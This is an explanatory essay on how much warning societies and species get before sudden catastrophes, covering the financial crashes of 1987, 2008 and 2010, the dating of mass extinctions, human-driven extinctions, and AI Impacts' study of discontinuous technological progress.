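By 1987 many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling stocks as prices fell, guided by a computer model. This could protect one investor, but if many used it at once, their sales would push prices down and prompt more sales. On 12 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (Carlson 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

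Share prices fell by more than 9 percent that week. Investors still had more shares to sell under the models, and on Monday 19 October the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, fell by about 20 percent. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40 percent of that day's sales in the futures market, excluding sales by market makers. Regulators later disagreed about how much of the crash the insurers had caused.

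A more dangerous problem came overnight. Traders who had lost money on futures owed the Chicago exchange's clearinghouse about ten times the usual payments, due before trading began on Tuesday. To pay, they needed loans from banks that were already nervous about lending to them. Before the markets opened, the Federal Reserve announced it was ready to supply cash to the financial system, and its officials telephoned the big New York banks to keep them lending. Citicorp's chairman reportedly said the bank's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with a usual $200 million to $400 million. The traders paid on time.

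Attempts to halt trading had mixed results. On Monday the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, said he might discuss a very brief halt, and some traders hurried to sell before a halt could stop them. On Tuesday two Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index futures and options around midday. Shares began to recover but fell again when the futures market reopened about an hour later. They rose more steadily that afternoon, once enough companies had promised to buy back their own shares.

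After the 1987 crash, exchanges wrote rules for pausing trading, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. With a fixed rule, traders don't have to guess what officials will do, though they may still rush to sell as prices approach the level that triggers a pause.

### September and October 2008

The 2008 crisis followed a long boom in American house prices and mortgage debt. A specific warning came on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage investments. Thirteen months later, on 15 September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Lehman depended on short-term loans rather than ordinary deposits, and its lenders could refuse to renew them.

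| Event | Date | Days after Lehman's failure |
|---|---|---|
| A large money-market fund reports losses on Lehman debt | 16 September 2008 | 1 |
| US Treasury announces a guarantee for money-market funds | 19 September 2008 | 4 |
| House of Representatives rejects the rescue bill | 29 September 2008 | 14 |
| President Bush signs the rescue law | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| Treasury announces that it will put capital into banks | 14 October 2008 | 29 |
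| US recession ends | June 2009 | About 270 |

Investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of money-market funds within days, much faster than Congress could pass a law. The Treasury was able to guarantee the funds on the fourth day by using money from an account Congress had set up in 1934 for a different purpose. Replacing the banks' lost capital took longer because it required new legislation.

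American output fell by about 4 percent from its peak in late 2007 to its low in the second quarter of 2009, and unemployment kept rising until October 2009. The recession was severe but far milder than the Depression. The quick rescue is probably part of the reason, but by 2008 the country also had deposit insurance and unemployment benefits, so comparing the two downturns doesn't show how much the rescue helped.

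### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Frantic trading raises volume, so the program would sell faster as the market became more disorderly.

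Traders who buy and resell within the day usually absorb such sales, but they avoid holding much for long. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, calculates from records of every trade that these traders' combined position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell. As buyers ran out, the futures fell 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

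The fastest part of the fall was over before any person could have reacted. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the Chicago exchange, described a drop of 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in about half a second. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and buyers returned. By 3:08 the futures had recovered nearly all their losses.

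The pause covered only the futures market. Elsewhere, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges had to cancel them after the close. The pause suited this crash because nothing had happened to make American companies worth less. A pause can't restore money a bank has already lost. Lebanon froze bank deposits in 2019, and Laeven and Valencia cite an estimate that its financial system had lost about $70 billion, more than three times the country's annual output.

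### Which crashes harmed a whole society

| Crash | Specific warning | From the crash to the low | Response | Civilization-wide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1933 | Weeks at most | 3½ years (output) | More than 3 years | Yes |
| October 1987 | 1 week | 1 day (most of the fall in shares) | Less than a day | No |
| September 2008 | 13 months | 9 months (output) | 4 to 29 days | Yes |
| May 2010 | Minutes at most | 13 minutes (futures) | A 5-second pause after 13 minutes | No |

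The crashes of 1987 and 2010 were the fastest, but neither seriously harmed most of a society. Share prices can collapse in a day because they are only the prices at which people are currently willing to trade. Output and employment fall more slowly, as firms run out of credit, cancel orders and lay people off. Four famous cases are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that a crash can happen too fast for investors to react and still leave a government time to respond.

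### How good the warnings are

Henry Paulson, Timothy Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who helped lead the American response in 2008, have described financial crises as largely unpredictable. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tested this view with data from 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It put a country in the "red zone" if credit had grown unusually fast over three years and asset prices had also risen sharply. For businesses, this meant that debt had grown relative to the economy by an amount in the top fifth of all cases, and share prices by an amount in the top third. For households, the paper used household debt and house prices.

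The chance of a crisis within three years was about 40 percent in the red zone, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. A "yellow zone" with lower thresholds caught more crises but raised many more false alarms.

| Signal | Years flagged | Crisis within three years | False alarms | Crises flagged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 41 (55%) | 20 of 50 |
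| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 72 (63%) | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36%) | 109 (64%) | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 4 (21%) | 7 of 44 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 (20%) | 412 (80%) | 41 of 50 |

(Each year in which a country met the conditions counts separately.)

When the business signal was right, it first appeared an average of 2.9 years before the crisis, long enough to make banks hold more capital or to restrict risky lending. But it gave little idea of when the crisis would begin. The chance of a crisis beginning was about 13 percent in the first year, another 13 in the second and 19 in the third. Paulson was therefore right that nobody could predict the timing, but governments could often have known that the danger was unusually high.

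Some of the false alarms were only early. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and the study dates the US crisis to 2007. The warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false because the crisis came more than three years later. Other alarms may look false because a government acted on them and prevented a crisis.

Greenwood and colleagues found that economic growth was close to normal after false alarms, which they take as a hint that such alarms cost little. This evidence is weak, because governments that tightened credit in response may have slowed economies that would otherwise have grown faster. Still, a crisis is so expensive that acting on a 40 percent chance seems reasonable unless the precautions cost nearly as much.

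Hindsight explains only part of the result. When the team ended the data in 2000 to leave out the 2008 crisis, the business signal worked about as well and the household signal worked better. The results weakened somewhat when the team also set the thresholds using only pre-2000 data. An official in 2004 could have seen much of the same pattern, but would have had to defend unpopular limits on lending for three years while house prices kept rising.

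### Having a rescuer ready

Bank runs now leave less time to respond than they did in 2008. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. About 90 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, and customers could move their money online. By Sunday 12 March, American authorities had promised to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, and the Federal Reserve had created a new source of loans for other banks. Laeven and Valencia credit this early action with stopping the runs from becoming a systemic crisis.

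The rescuers could act over a weekend because they already had the legal powers and the money. Preparation can also make a rescue less urgent. In the example of the bank with 100 depositors, if the bank's owners funded another $10 million of loans, 40 depositors could safely leave instead of 30. After 2008, regulators required banks to hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly. Laeven and Valencia think these reforms, along with prompt government support, help explain why the pandemic of 2020 did not set off a wave of banking crises.

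But lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. A government that gets better at stopping runs may therefore allow larger debts to build up, unless it also limits the risks banks can take.

### How often crises happen

Laeven and Valencia count 164 systemic banking crises from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases. Assuming about 190 countries throughout, that is a risk of roughly 1.5 percent per country per year, or one crisis every 65 years. Greenwood and colleagues' data give about 4 percent a year, or one every 25 years. The two studies cover different countries and define a crisis differently. Laeven and Valencia generally require major government intervention as well as bank distress, so they leave out the American bank failures of 2023.

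Crises also tend to hit several countries at once, because banks lend across borders and suffer from the same shocks, so a worldwide rate can't be calculated by treating each country as independent. Since 1929, only the Depression and the 2008 crisis have clearly been global financial crises. That suggests about two per century, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

*Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008), the research behind NBER's figure for the Depression, provides the longest record of large falls in output, whatever their cause. It found 152 falls of at least 10 percent in output per person across 36 countries, which implies a risk of about 3.5 percent a year, or one fall every 29 years in a typical country. The average fall was a little over 20 percent and took about three and a half years from peak to low point, so the Depression was unusually deep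 but did not take especially long.

Many of these slumps came from war rather than finance. For example, French output per person fell by 41 percent between 1939 and 1944. A forecaster interested only in financial crashes should therefore use a rate lower than 3.5 percent.

A study by Barro, quoted in The American Prospect, found 195 stock-market crashes and 84 depressions in 25 countries, with 58 cases in which the two roughly coincided. About 30 percent of the crashes came with a depression, and 69 percent of the depressions came with a crash. A crash is therefore a good reason to prepare for a depression, even though most crashes don't come with one. But it may not give much notice, because in some of the 58 cases the economy could already have been shrinking when share prices fell.

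## How fast species died out

Current dating shows that most of the great mass extinctions were much shorter than the figures of up to 30 million years sometimes quoted in online discussions. Those longer figures seem to support the view that collapse is usually slow. Even a good geological date for an extinction can be off by 50,000 years.

### Dating the five great extinctions

The best dates come from zircons, tiny crystals in volcanic ash. A forming zircon takes in uranium but almost no lead, so nearly all the lead inside it today comes from uranium that has since decayed at a known rate. If one ash bed lies just below the rock where species disappear and another just above, geologists can date both and subtract. Burgess, Bowring and Shen (2014), in *High-precision timeline for Earth's most severe extinction*, did this at Meishan in eastern China for the end-Permian extinction, the worst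 of the five:

251.941 − 251.880 = 0.061 million years.

The two dates have margins of error of 37,000 and 31,000 years, so the estimate of 61,000 years has a margin of about 48,000 years (√(37,000² + 31,000²)). The team treats that estimate as a maximum because the extinction looks more abrupt where sediment built up faster.

| Extinction | Millions of years ago | Current estimate of duration | Figure in online discussions |
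|---|---|---|---|
| Late Ordovician | 443 | 400,000 years (60,000–860,000) | 30 million years |
| Late Devonian | 372 | Pulses of about 90,000 and 110,000 years, within 700,000–800,000 years | 500,000 to 25 million years |
| End-Permian | 252 | 61,000 years or less | 200,000 to 15 million years |
| End-Triassic | 201.6 | About 50,000 years | Under 10,000 years |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | Too short to measure; the worst probably came within years | 1,000 to 71,000 years |

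The Ordovician figure comes from *Tempo of the Late Ordovician mass extinction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). For the Devonian, Da Silva, Sinnesael and colleagues counted cycles in the rock that follow slow changes in the Earth's orbit (*Anchoring the Late Devonian mass extinction in absolute time*, 2020). *Forty years later* (Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill, 2023) cites the end-Triassic figure, which is the length of a crisis in which the oceans lost oxygen.

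Some of the very long figures are out of date. *Late Ordovician Mass Extinction* recounts how researchers cut the estimated length of the Ordovician event from 35 million years to between 0.5 and 1 million by narrowing the date of the main glaciation to a single geological stage. Other long figures depend on what counts as one event. *Timing and periodicity of Phanerozoic marine biodiversity and environmental change* describes a Late Devonian crisis that lasted about 13 million years. Diversity did fall, but mainly because unusually few new species appeared, so the length of the crisis is a poor measure of how fast species died out.

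Estimates of how long the end-Permian extinction lasted have shrunk repeatedly. Researchers put it at 10 million years before they recognized an earlier crisis as a separate event (*Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies*). *Calibrating the End-Permian Mass Extinction* (2011) lowered the estimate to less than 200,000 years, and a 2018 study led by Shen lowered it to about 31,000. Shen thinks the extinction may have taken only thousands of years, but current dating can't resolve anything much shorter than 30,000, according to the Nanjing institute where he worked (NIGPAS, 2018). Jonathan Payne, an outside geologist, suggests that the main pulse may have lasted just a few centuries (MIT News, *An extinction without warning*).

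Researchers still disagree about how fast marine species died out. According to *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery*, some see two marine pulses about 60,000 years apart, while others see one pulse or a longer interval of up to 200,000 years. On land, in South Africa's Karoo Basin, the crisis seems to have lasted about a million years.

### Bursts inside long averages

Even 60,000 years is a long time for most animals. A clam that breeds every year would have 60,000 generations to adapt, yet the end-Permian extinction killed about 81 percent of marine species, by Marshall and colleagues' preferred estimate. (The more familiar figure of 96 percent was the upper limit of an older calculation.) Either conditions became too harsh for species to adapt to at any pace, or the killing came in much shorter bursts.

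There is some evidence that the extinction at the end of the Triassic came in bursts. Magnetic particles in cooling lava line up with the Earth's magnetic pole, which wanders over time, so lavas that cooled thousands of years apart usually record different directions. Dennis Kent's team found five early pulses of lava spread over about 40,000 years, each with a single magnetic direction, so each lasted less than a century. The team attributes most of the deaths to volcanic winters, though the leading hypothesis has long been heat from carbon dioxide (Krajick 2024, *Dinosaurs Thrived After Ice, Not Fire*). If Kent is right, the crisis was largely a series of separate disasters, each short enough to fit within a human lifetime.

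Zhang and colleagues divide the Ordovician extinction into a cooling phase that lasted 340,000 years and a warming phase that lasted 60,000. They calculate that species disappeared about eight times as fast during the warming and conclude that the speed of climate change determined the speed of extinction. But within their margin of error, the warming phase could have lasted as long as 370,000 years. Species would then have disappeared at about 12 percent per 100,000 years, about 1.5 times the cooling phase's rate of 8 percent. Even on their best estimate, the sea warmed by an average of only 0.012°C per century, so any warming that was sudden within an animal's lifetime must have come in bursts too short for the dating to detect.

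It is also unclear how much warning there was. At Penglaitan in southern China, 27 meters of rock record the run-up to the end-Permian extinction, compared with 30 centimeters for the whole extinction interval at Meishan. Shen's team found no sign at Penglaitan that species had begun to die out in the 30,000 years before the extinction. But at Meishan, Burgess and colleagues found that the chemistry of the carbon in the sea began to shift about 60,000 years before the extinction, then swung sharply just before it. *Centennial scale sequences of environmental deterioration preceded the end-Permian mass extinction* also places environmental damage before the die-off, and cites evidence that the Siberian eruptions, the leading suspected cause, went on for at least 900,000 years. Chemical changes might therefore have given warning long before species losses did.

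### How sparse fossils hide a sudden death

Most surveys of extinction sort fossils by geological stage. In the 1982 study that singled out the five great extinctions, a stage averaged 7.4 million years. The median marine species lasts about 2 million years, so some 90 percent of species would disappear in a stage of that length without any catastrophe. Long stages also make sudden extinctions look slower than they were. The last stage of the Triassic may have lasted 7 million years, so if its losses all came within 50,000 years, averaging them over the whole stage understates the rate by a factor of about 140.

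Even with better dates, the last fossil found of a species is nearly always older than its last living member. Philip Signor and Jere Lipps described this problem in 1982, and it is now called the Signor–Lipps effect. In an extreme case, paleontologists thought the coelacanth, a fish, had died out with the dinosaurs until a live one turned up in 1938.

Suppose 100 species all die on the same afternoon. Each layer of rock covers 10,000 years, and collectors have a 10 percent chance of finding any given species in any given layer. The share of species they find somewhere in the last *k* layers is

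1 − 0.9^*k*.

| Years before the extinction | Layers left (*k*) | Species that collectors find from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 30 | 96 |
| 200,000 | 20 | 88 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 65 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |

Taken literally, these finds would suggest a decline lasting hundreds of thousands of years, with rare species dying out first. If collectors have a chance *p* of finding a species in each layer, its last fossil lies on average (1 − *p*)/*p* layers too early. The gap is one layer for a species they find half the time, but 49 layers, or 490,000 years, for one they find 2 percent of the time.

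This gives paleontologists a test, because common species should disappear close to the true date. In Antarctica, some molluscs seem to decline well before the end-Cretaceous boundary. *Macrofossil evidence for a rapid and severe Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction in Antarctica* finds that most common species last until just below the boundary, and attributes the earlier losses mainly to patchy sampling of rare species. *Recognition of a likely two phased extinction at the K-Pg boundary* argues instead that the earlier extinction was real, and finds little sign in the rocks that a fall in sea level created a false one.

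Nawrot, Scarponi and colleagues (2018), in *Stratigraphic signatures of mass extinctions*, traced shells of living mollusc species through recent sediments of Italy's Po plain. If all those species died today, the sediments would show a complex extinction history that never happened. Missing rock can have the opposite effect, making a gradual decline look like a sudden disappearance. So geologists can often put an upper limit on how long an extinction took, but they can rarely tell whether it took a century or a week.

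### The Chicxulub impact

The clearest case of a shock without warning is the asteroid, at least 10 kilometers across, that struck Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago. At 20 kilometers a second, it would have covered the distance from the Moon to the Earth in a little over five hours, and no animal that saw it coming could have prepared.

Debris from the impact flew above the atmosphere and heated the air as it fell back around the world within hours. Some researchers think this killed most large animals caught in the open, while others calculate that the falling particles shielded the ground from much of the heat. Soot, sulfur and dust then darkened the sky within weeks. In 2023 Cem Berk Senel and his colleagues simulated the effect of fine rock dust, using grain sizes they measured at a site in North Dakota. In their model, dust alone stops photosynthesis for almost two years and stays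 in the air for up to 15 years, helping to cool the Earth's surface by as much as 15°C.

Animals that lived in burrows or water had some protection from the heat. In the dark that followed, small animals had an advantage because they needed less food, as did animals that ate something other than fresh plants. Many freshwater animals lived on food chains that began with dead leaves, and some early birds could probably eat seeds left in the soil. Crocodiles can go months without a meal. Very few land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms survived.

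The survivors had evolved these traits for other reasons before the impact, so they did not have to adapt in the time available, which was far too short for most species. People today would similarly have to rely on stored food, but the world's grain stocks would last about four months without a harvest, compared with nearly two years of darkness. However, astronomers have found almost all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, so people would probably have years of warning before another such impact, unless the object was a comet.

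### When people arrived

A species can die out without any worldwide disaster if it meets a predator or disease it has never encountered. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around 1300 and found nine species of moa, flightless birds whose only large predator had been an eagle. All nine were gone within about 150 years, perhaps within a century. The settlers probably numbered no more than a few thousand during that time, but moa took years to mature and laid few eggs, so even modest hunting could kill them faster than they bred. Ancient DNA shows no sign that moa were declining before people came.

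Disease can wipe out a species even faster. Black rats reached Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, in 1899. Both native rat species had vanished by 1908, and DNA from museum specimens suggests that they died from a parasite the black rats carried.

On the continents, many large mammals died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Steinhardt's draft compares the losses by region.

| Region | Large mammal species lost | Share lost |
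|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa and Arabia | 7 of 136 | 5% |
| India, Southeast Asia and South China | 8 of 97 | 8% |
| Rest of Eurasia and North Africa | 22 of 96 | 23% |
| South and Central America, Caribbean | 51 of 93 | 55% |
| North America | 57 of 86 | 66% |
| Australia, New Zealand and nearby islands | 38 of 56 | 68% |

The draft says that 34 percent of all mammals died out, but that figure matches its tally of mammals weighing 10 kilograms or more. In that group, the largest share died out among the heaviest species, at 79 percent of those over a tonne, compared with 10 percent of those weighing 10 to 50 kilograms.

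Steinhardt argues that Africa's losses were light because its animals had long lived alongside humans and their ancestors, and so could evolve defenses as human hunters became more skilled. American and Australian animals met skilled hunters suddenly. Another possible explanation is that Africa's most vulnerable species died out before this count begins, in which case the low figure would partly reflect which species were left.

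### Evolutionary rescue

Biologists call it "evolutionary rescue" when a population heading for extinction adapts quickly enough to recover. Animals without a protective inherited trait die off while the few that have it multiply, and the population survives if those few become numerous enough before the rest are gone.

Suppose a new disease halves the unprotected part of a population in each generation, while animals that inherit resistance increase by 20 percent. If 10 out of 10,000 animals are resistant at the start, the population after *t* generations is roughly

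*N*(*t*) = 9,990 × 0.5^*t* + 10 × 1.2^*t*.

The population falls to about 71 in the ninth generation and then recovers, returning to 10,000 after 38 generations. A population of 1,000 with the same proportion of resistant animals would start with only one. By the formula, it would fall to about seven animals, but chance matters more than averages in a population that small. If litter sizes vary at random around the average, ten resistant animals have a 98 percent chance of founding a lasting line, but a single one has only a 31 percent chance. Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez found a similar pattern in 2009 when they put yeast in water too salty for it. Large populations were much more likely to recover than small ones.

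Australia's rabbits were well placed to adapt to a new disease before it wiped them out, because there were hundreds of millions of them and they breed within months of birth. In 1950 the government released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Within about seven years, a strain that had killed some 90 percent of ordinary rabbits was killing only about a quarter of those from one heavily exposed population. The virus also became milder, so the rabbits' evolution only partly explains their survival. Moa had perhaps 15 to 30 generations between the settlers' arrival and extinction. That might have been enough time to adapt if some birds had inherited a strong fear of people, but there were far fewer moa than rabbits, and no single gene could have protected them from spears, dogs and fire.

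### Hunting or climate

The main dispute about the continental extinctions is whether people or a changing climate caused them. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, who think both contributed. They think people were almost entirely responsible in Australia and on most islands, and mainly responsible in North America, but that climate caused most of the losses in Eurasia.

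The strongest evidence that hunters wiped out these animals is that most of them had survived earlier ice ages and thaws, then disappeared after people spread. Critics reply that archaeologists have found few sites where people killed the lost species, and that in North America the last losses came during sharp swings in temperature. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and his colleagues reported, based on radiocarbon dates, that North American declines tracked climate rather than growth in the human population. But this record is uncertain too, because few remains have been found. DNA in Alaskan soil suggests that mammoths lived there for thousands of years after the youngest bones found in the area, so hunting can't be ruled out just because a species' last known bones are older than the first known campsite.

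Hunting could have wiped out a species even if people killed only a small share of the animals each year. If a herd can grow by 5 percent a year and hunters take 7 percent, it shrinks by about 2 percent a year, and 100,000 animals fall to 100 in roughly 340 years. Most predators would go hungry and decline before they killed the last of their prey. Steinhardt points out that people could live on other animals and plants and keep killing the rare animals whenever they met them.

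### Learning within a generation

Societies can change much faster than species because people can copy a defense instead of inheriting it. Suppose again that 10 people out of 10,000 have a protective habit, such as running uphill after an earthquake, and that everyone who has it teaches one new person a week. The whole population has it in ten weeks, and nobody has to die for it to spread. Fossil durations are therefore a poor direct estimate of how long a society would need to adapt, just as our species' low natural extinction rate is little help in estimating the dangers we create.

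But copying helps only if someone already has the answer and other people can tell that it works. Many defenses also need cooperation. One family can flee a wave by itself, but it can't enforce a quarantine or save a species its neighbors are still hunting. The people who hunted the moa to extinction could learn as fast as anyone alive today, and they had about six generations to do so. Someone who lived to fifty would have seen perhaps a third of the decline.

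## How often technology jumped ahead of its trend

Technology usually advances in small steps because people can improve a tool each time they make one, so anyone who follows its progress can guess roughly where it will be in a few years. Occasionally, a single step, called a discontinuity or jump, equals decades or centuries of progress at the earlier pace. If dangerous technologies tend to arrive this way, even people who watch a trend closely may get no specific warning.

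### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, began searching the history of technology for jumps in 2015. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. The researchers choose a metric, collect its record values over time and decide whether past progress looks more like a straight line or exponential growth. For a straight line, the size of a jump is

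(new value − last value) / yearly progress − years since the last value.

Suppose a metric has risen by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years rather than five, so the new value arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a surprising value may only mean that the guess about the trend was wrong.

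The first nuclear weapons are a good test case. The metric is explosive power per weight, with TNT set at 1. Gunpowder, from about the year 800, scores 0.5, and the strongest explosive of 1942 scored 1.85. At that pace, power per weight doubled about every 605 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 scored about 4,500, which is 11.25 doublings above 1.85:

11.25 × 605 ≈ 6,800 years of progress in three years.

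AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to 7,000 years. That figure is much less certain than the jump itself. A linear trend through the same data puts the bomb 3.8 million years early, and an exponential trend that leaves out gunpowder still puts it more than 3,000 years early. Progress didn't slow down afterward. Grace (2015), *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that by 1960 the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT by weight.

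The cost of explosive power did not make such a jump. In 2014 dollars, the explosive equivalent of a ton of TNT cost about $16,800 with an early atomic bomb, counting only the cost of building one more bomb, or $111,000 when the cost of the whole wartime project is divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, not counting the rest of the bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing during the war, and a tenth as much by 1950.

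AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the metrics people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement. But a forecaster who tracked only the cost of explosives would have seen no sign in 1945 that one plane could now destroy a city.

### Ten large jumps

In the last full update, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends. Ten events had produced large, robust jumps.

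| Event | Metric | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
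| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 6,800 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Five were clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 were departures from trends too patchy to judge. AI Impacts' main results page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), lists 38 trends instead of 37, 12 of which (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump.

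Hardly any of the ten events harmed a society. The exceptions are nuclear weapons and the missiles that later carried them. Missiles cut the shortest time for an attack between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, leaving people far less time to take shelter. The *Great Eastern*, by contrast, never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a letter of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month. Useful inventions have also tended to take decades to spread.

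Several famous inventions produced no robust jump on the metrics AI Impacts studied. US syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. The previous drug worked nearly as well in patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the records are poor, and two obscure earlier gins look like bigger advances. After the printing press, the number of books rose sharply, though not by much more than in some nearby centuries. The growth rate changed more clearly, with book production doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out.

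### Jumps that people could have seen coming

A metric can jump because a technology it doesn't yet capture has been improving steadily. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, and by then they were four times as fast as liners, so years of improvement in planes showed up in the Atlantic speed record all at once.

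Grace points out that people could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. A missile that coasts most of the way across an ocean has to be extremely fast, and rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds. There was no such trend for nuclear weapons. AI Impacts notes that even physicists didn't generally think them possible until a few years before their use.

In 15 of the 38 trends, the pace of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41°C a year, but rose by 5.7°C a year after the new ceramics appeared. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes of pace as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a society that survives the first jump should treat it as a warning of more rapid change soon after.

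### A less selective sample

AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions from people who suspected a jump, then looked for data on the promising ones. This is a sensible way to find jumps, but it is likely to overstate how common they are, so the group treats its 32 percent as a loose upper limit.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50, or 24 percent, had discontinuities he called big, including aviation, printing, radar and transistors. He guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust jump, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

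The guess of one-third has a little support. AI Impacts had already studied seven technologies that Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three. Applying that share to his twelve gives about five technologies, or 10 percent of the 50. But the samples are small. Even if Sempere judged every case correctly, 4 in 50 would be consistent with a true share from about 2 to 19 percent.

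Another problem is that the list mixes fields as broad as robotics with products as narrow as condoms. Sempere found big jumps equally common in both groups, even though a broad field has more chances to contain one. Wikipedia's editors may also have favored technologies that changed a lot, which would make the share too high. Sempere thinks the demand for robust data makes it too low, because it excludes cases like printing, where he believes a real jump occurred but the records are bad. A range of 8 to 24 percent seems fair given what is known, but it is not the chance of a catastrophe.

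These are shares of technologies over their whole history, so the chance in any one year is much lower. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year. Sempere got a similar figure by multiplying a 10 percent chance that a technology ever jumps by a 1 percent chance that the jump comes in a given year. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because he counted years from 1750 at the earliest, while some of AI Impacts' trends go back thousands of years.

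### Gradual for shipbuilders, sudden for the Aztecs

A reader of Sempere's survey objected that, with enough hindsight and metrics, a historian can make almost any development look continuous. The reader proposed asking instead whether a change was sudden for other large groups and their decision-makers. For example, the reader asked whether progress in ships was gradual for the Aztecs or for Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns.

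Progress in ships could look very gradual to the people building them. AI Impacts found that the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876 fit a steadily accelerating curve, with no ship more than ten years ahead of it. Measured against the group's usual straight lines and exponentials, the same ships showed eleven jumps in tonnage. The Aztecs saw none of the earlier progress that let Europeans cross the ocean, and their capital fell three years after the first Spanish ships reached their coast. Japan's rulers had more notice, because Dutch traders told them in 1852 that an American squadron was coming. But it arrived the next year with steam warships that Japan could not match, and by March 1854 the shogunate had signed a treaty opening two ports.

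A smooth curve therefore measures the time available to people who can see the curve and know what it means. Suppose a technology doubles in power every year and becomes dangerous at 1,000 units. The warning time is

doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / level when someone first notices).

The technology's makers, who follow it from 1 unit, have ten years to adapt. A regulator who first notices it at 100 units has a little over three years, and a public that notices it at 500 has one. A foreign city that learns of it only when someone attacks has none. Even though the curve has no jump, whether the change is too fast depends on when each group notices it.

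People who develop a technology can share what they know, but wartime secrecy often prevents this. Sempere gives the example of radar, which the Allies improved through several versions. German submarine crews could not follow that work, and radar became a serious danger to them soon after the Allies deployed it. Even without secrecy, researchers who see a measure of progress rise may not realize what the increase will mean for everyone else.

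This objection weakens any attempt to use smooth progress as reassurance, but the count of jumps is still useful. A jump that surprises even a technology's makers will usually surprise outsiders too, so the share of technologies that have jumped is more likely to understate than overstate how often a new technology surprised somebody. That share doesn't measure harm, and in most of AI Impacts' ten cases the surprise did very little.

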